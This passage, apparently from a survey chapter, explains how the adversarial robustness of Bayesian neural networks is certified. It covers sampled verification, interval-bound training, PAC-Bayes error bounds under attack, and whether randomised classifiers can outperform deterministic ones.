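Sampling avoids the boxes. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) draws networks from the posterior and checks each one with existing verification tools for ordinary networks. If 100 independent draws all pass, P_safe is at least 97% with 95% confidence. Wicker and colleagues object that such an estimate is not a certificate, because it could be wrong by chance. Randomised smoothing has the same limitation, and its small, known risk of error has proved acceptable. Sampling also works with wide weight noise, although each sampled network must still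 be small enough, or suitably trained, for the tools to verify.

### Training a BNN to be certifiable

A network is easier to certify if it has trained for the purpose. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, replace the usual likelihood of each label with

λ · p(y | x, w) + (1 − λ) · min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of p(y | x + δ, w)

The first term rewards accuracy on the clean image, and the second rewards accuracy on the worst permitted version of it. The exact minimum in the second term takes too long to compute, so interval propagation is used to find a lower bound instead. PGD may miss the worst image and so underestimate the loss, whereas using this bound never underestimates it.

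The worst-case image here depends on one setting of the weights, whereas in Adv-BNN it depends on the whole distribution q. The product of these modified likelihoods and the prior is therefore a fixed target, which HMC or variational inference can approximate. This target is not an ordinary Bayesian posterior, because the modified likelihood need not sum to 1 over the labels, although Wicker and colleagues call it a well-defined probability. The reason is the same as for the likelihood with label-dependent attacks discussed earlier.

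The best networks had certified accuracies of 75% on MNIST and 73% on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1, and 50% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. The largest radius they could certify was twice that with the standard likelihood. Feng and colleagues found faults in the attacks used in this work, but the certificates do not depend on attacks. If the certificates are correct, the HMC network that Feng and colleagues reduced to about 6% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was not the one with 73% certified accuracy.

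These results are well below what ordinary networks had already achieved with the same kind of bound. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, certified about 98% of MNIST digits at 0.1 with a deterministic network. The architectures differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the posterior alone, but it gives no sign that learned noise makes certification easier.

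Fixed noise also has the stronger certificates on CIFAR-10. The Bayesian certificate covers changes of up to 1/255 in each of an image's 3,072 values. Such a change has an L2 length of at most 0.22, so a smoothing certificate with a radius of 0.25 covers all of them. The diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues certified more than 80% of images at that radius, while the Bayesian certificate held for 50%, but the diffusion classifier came three years later and used a much larger model.

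### Bounds on the error for new pictures

The certificates described so far each apply to one picture. PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", instead bounds the error of a weighted vote of classifiers on new pictures from the same source as the training data. The prior P is a distribution over classifiers fixed in advance, and the posterior Q is any distribution over them chosen after seeing the data, not necessarily by Bayes' rule.

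Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, extend this theory to altered pictures. For m training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new pictures ≤ error in training + √( [ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln((m + 1)/δ) ] / (2m) )

Both errors are averages over the individual classifiers in the vote, each tested on a randomly altered picture. The error of the vote itself is at most twice as large. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.03 if Q equals P, and 0.11 if the KL divergence is 100. It can be much larger for a large BNN. In the earlier example with ten million weights, the KL divergence was 8.2 million, so with CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures the square root would be 9. That bound would be useless, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

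The formula bounds the error for pictures altered at random according to some chosen distribution, which can be much lower than the error under the worst change. Viallard and colleagues therefore also bound the probability that at least one of n random changes fools the vote. This comes closer to the worst case as n grows, but never exceeds it. Their bridge to the worst case is

worst-case error ≤ average error + TV

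where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the randomly altered pictures differ in distribution from the worst ones. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 1 if the random changes never hit the exact worst picture, in which case the inequality says nothing.

Viallard and colleagues tested the theory on votes of decision trees, not BNNs, in two-class tasks such as telling the digit 1 from 7. They attacked the prior's vote with PGD at an L2 budget of 1 and then added a little random noise. After training on such attacks, the trees mislabelled 2.1% of the attacked digits, and the bound was 6.5%. They mislabelled 2.5% under at least one of 100 noisy versions of the attack, and the bound was 14.3%. These guarantees are tight enough to be informative, but they assume an attack aimed at the prior, whereas a white-box attacker would aim at the learned posterior.

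Two later papers bring the bounds closer to a true worst case. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) combines a PAC-Bayes bound with randomised smoothing, so that the guarantee for new pictures comes with a certified radius. Based on the theory, it penalises the spectral norm of the weights, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) trains a posterior on the attacked loss and bounds its error on both clean and attacked data, even if the attacker's budget differs from the one used in training. This is easier for linear models because the worst attack has an exact formula. With an L2 budget ε, the attack raises the size of the error from |y − w·x| to |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖.

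### Can a random classifier beat every deterministic one?

A guarantee for a random classifier does not show that it needed to be random. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under mild conditions on the data, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers beats it. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any random classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. In both papers, the attacker knows the probabilities and chooses an altered picture before the random draw. The results are compatible because the papers use different penalties for an attack and compare against different sets of deterministic classifiers.

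Mixing can clearly help if the designer has only a few classifiers to choose from. Suppose that classifier A fails on one altered version of a picture and classifier B fails on another. An attacker can always fool either one alone. If the defender tosses a coin between them, the attacker succeeds only half of the time. Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues make this exact:

error of the mixture = average error of its members − gap

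For each picture, the gap is the share of members that the attacker could fool separately, minus the largest share that one altered picture fools at once. In the example, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The mixture beats its best member only if the gap, averaged over pictures, exceeds the difference between the members' average error and the best member's error.

A BNN may have a large gap and still fail this test. In the two-input example, the attacker can fool 50% of the draws by attacking each one separately but only 25% with a single change, so the gap is 0.25 and a random draw is wrong 25% of the time. But the class also contains the network with w₂ = 0, which no change to x₂ can fool and which weight decay would find.

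With two labels, a deterministic classifier can always match the mixture if the designer can choose one from outside the original class. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier labels picture x as 1. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that outputs 1 when h(x) > t. Suppose a picture's true label is 1 and the attacker can lower h to 0.3 but no further. The random classifier is then wrong with probability 0.7, and the threshold classifiers are wrong for every t from 0.3 upwards, which is 70% of the thresholds. The same holds for pictures with the other label, where the attacker raises h as far as possible.

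The random classifier's error under attack is therefore the average of the threshold classifiers' errors, so at least one threshold classifier does at least as well as the random one. In the coin-toss example, h is 0.5 on both altered pictures, so if their true label is 1, any threshold below 0.5 labels both correctly. The resulting classifier does better than A, B and the mixture. For a BNN with two classes, the corresponding deterministic classifier applies a suitable threshold to the averaged prediction.

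This argument works because the picture with the lowest h is the attacker's best choice against every threshold. That is no longer true if the attacker incurs a penalty for changing a picture, as Pinot and colleagues assume. Suppose that two pictures with different labels can be altered into the same third picture, and that the attacker gains 1 for a misclassification but loses 0.6 for altering a picture. A deterministic classifier gives the third picture one label, so the attacker makes a net gain of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 by altering the original that has the other label. If the classifier instead chooses between the two labels with equal probability, an attack gains only 0.5 on average, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker leaves both pictures alone.

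Tests of robust accuracy limit how much an attacker can change a picture but don't penalize changes within that limit. The attacker would therefore attack both pictures in the example, and the random classifier would misclassify each one half of the time. The random and deterministic classifiers would both have 50% accuracy, which is consistent with Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues' theorem.

The theorem covers only two labels. With three, a random classifier can do strictly better than any deterministic one. For example, an attacker may be able to alter any two of three differently labelled pictures into the same picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared picture one label, which is wrong for at least one of the two originals, so it can protect only one of the three pictures and its robust accuracy is at most 33%. A random classifier can choose evenly between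 the two labels for each shared picture and get 50%. This arrangement is possible with an L2 budget. With an L-infinity budget, a ring of five pictures with three labels allows 50% for a random classifier and at most 40% for a deterministic one.

BNNs normally lose this advantage because they average over many draws to choose a label. As the number of draws grows, the choice becomes deterministic, and the limits of 33% and 40% apply. A BNN could instead label each picture from a single draw, but an attacker who submitted the same altered picture five times would then get at least one wrong answer 97% of the time.
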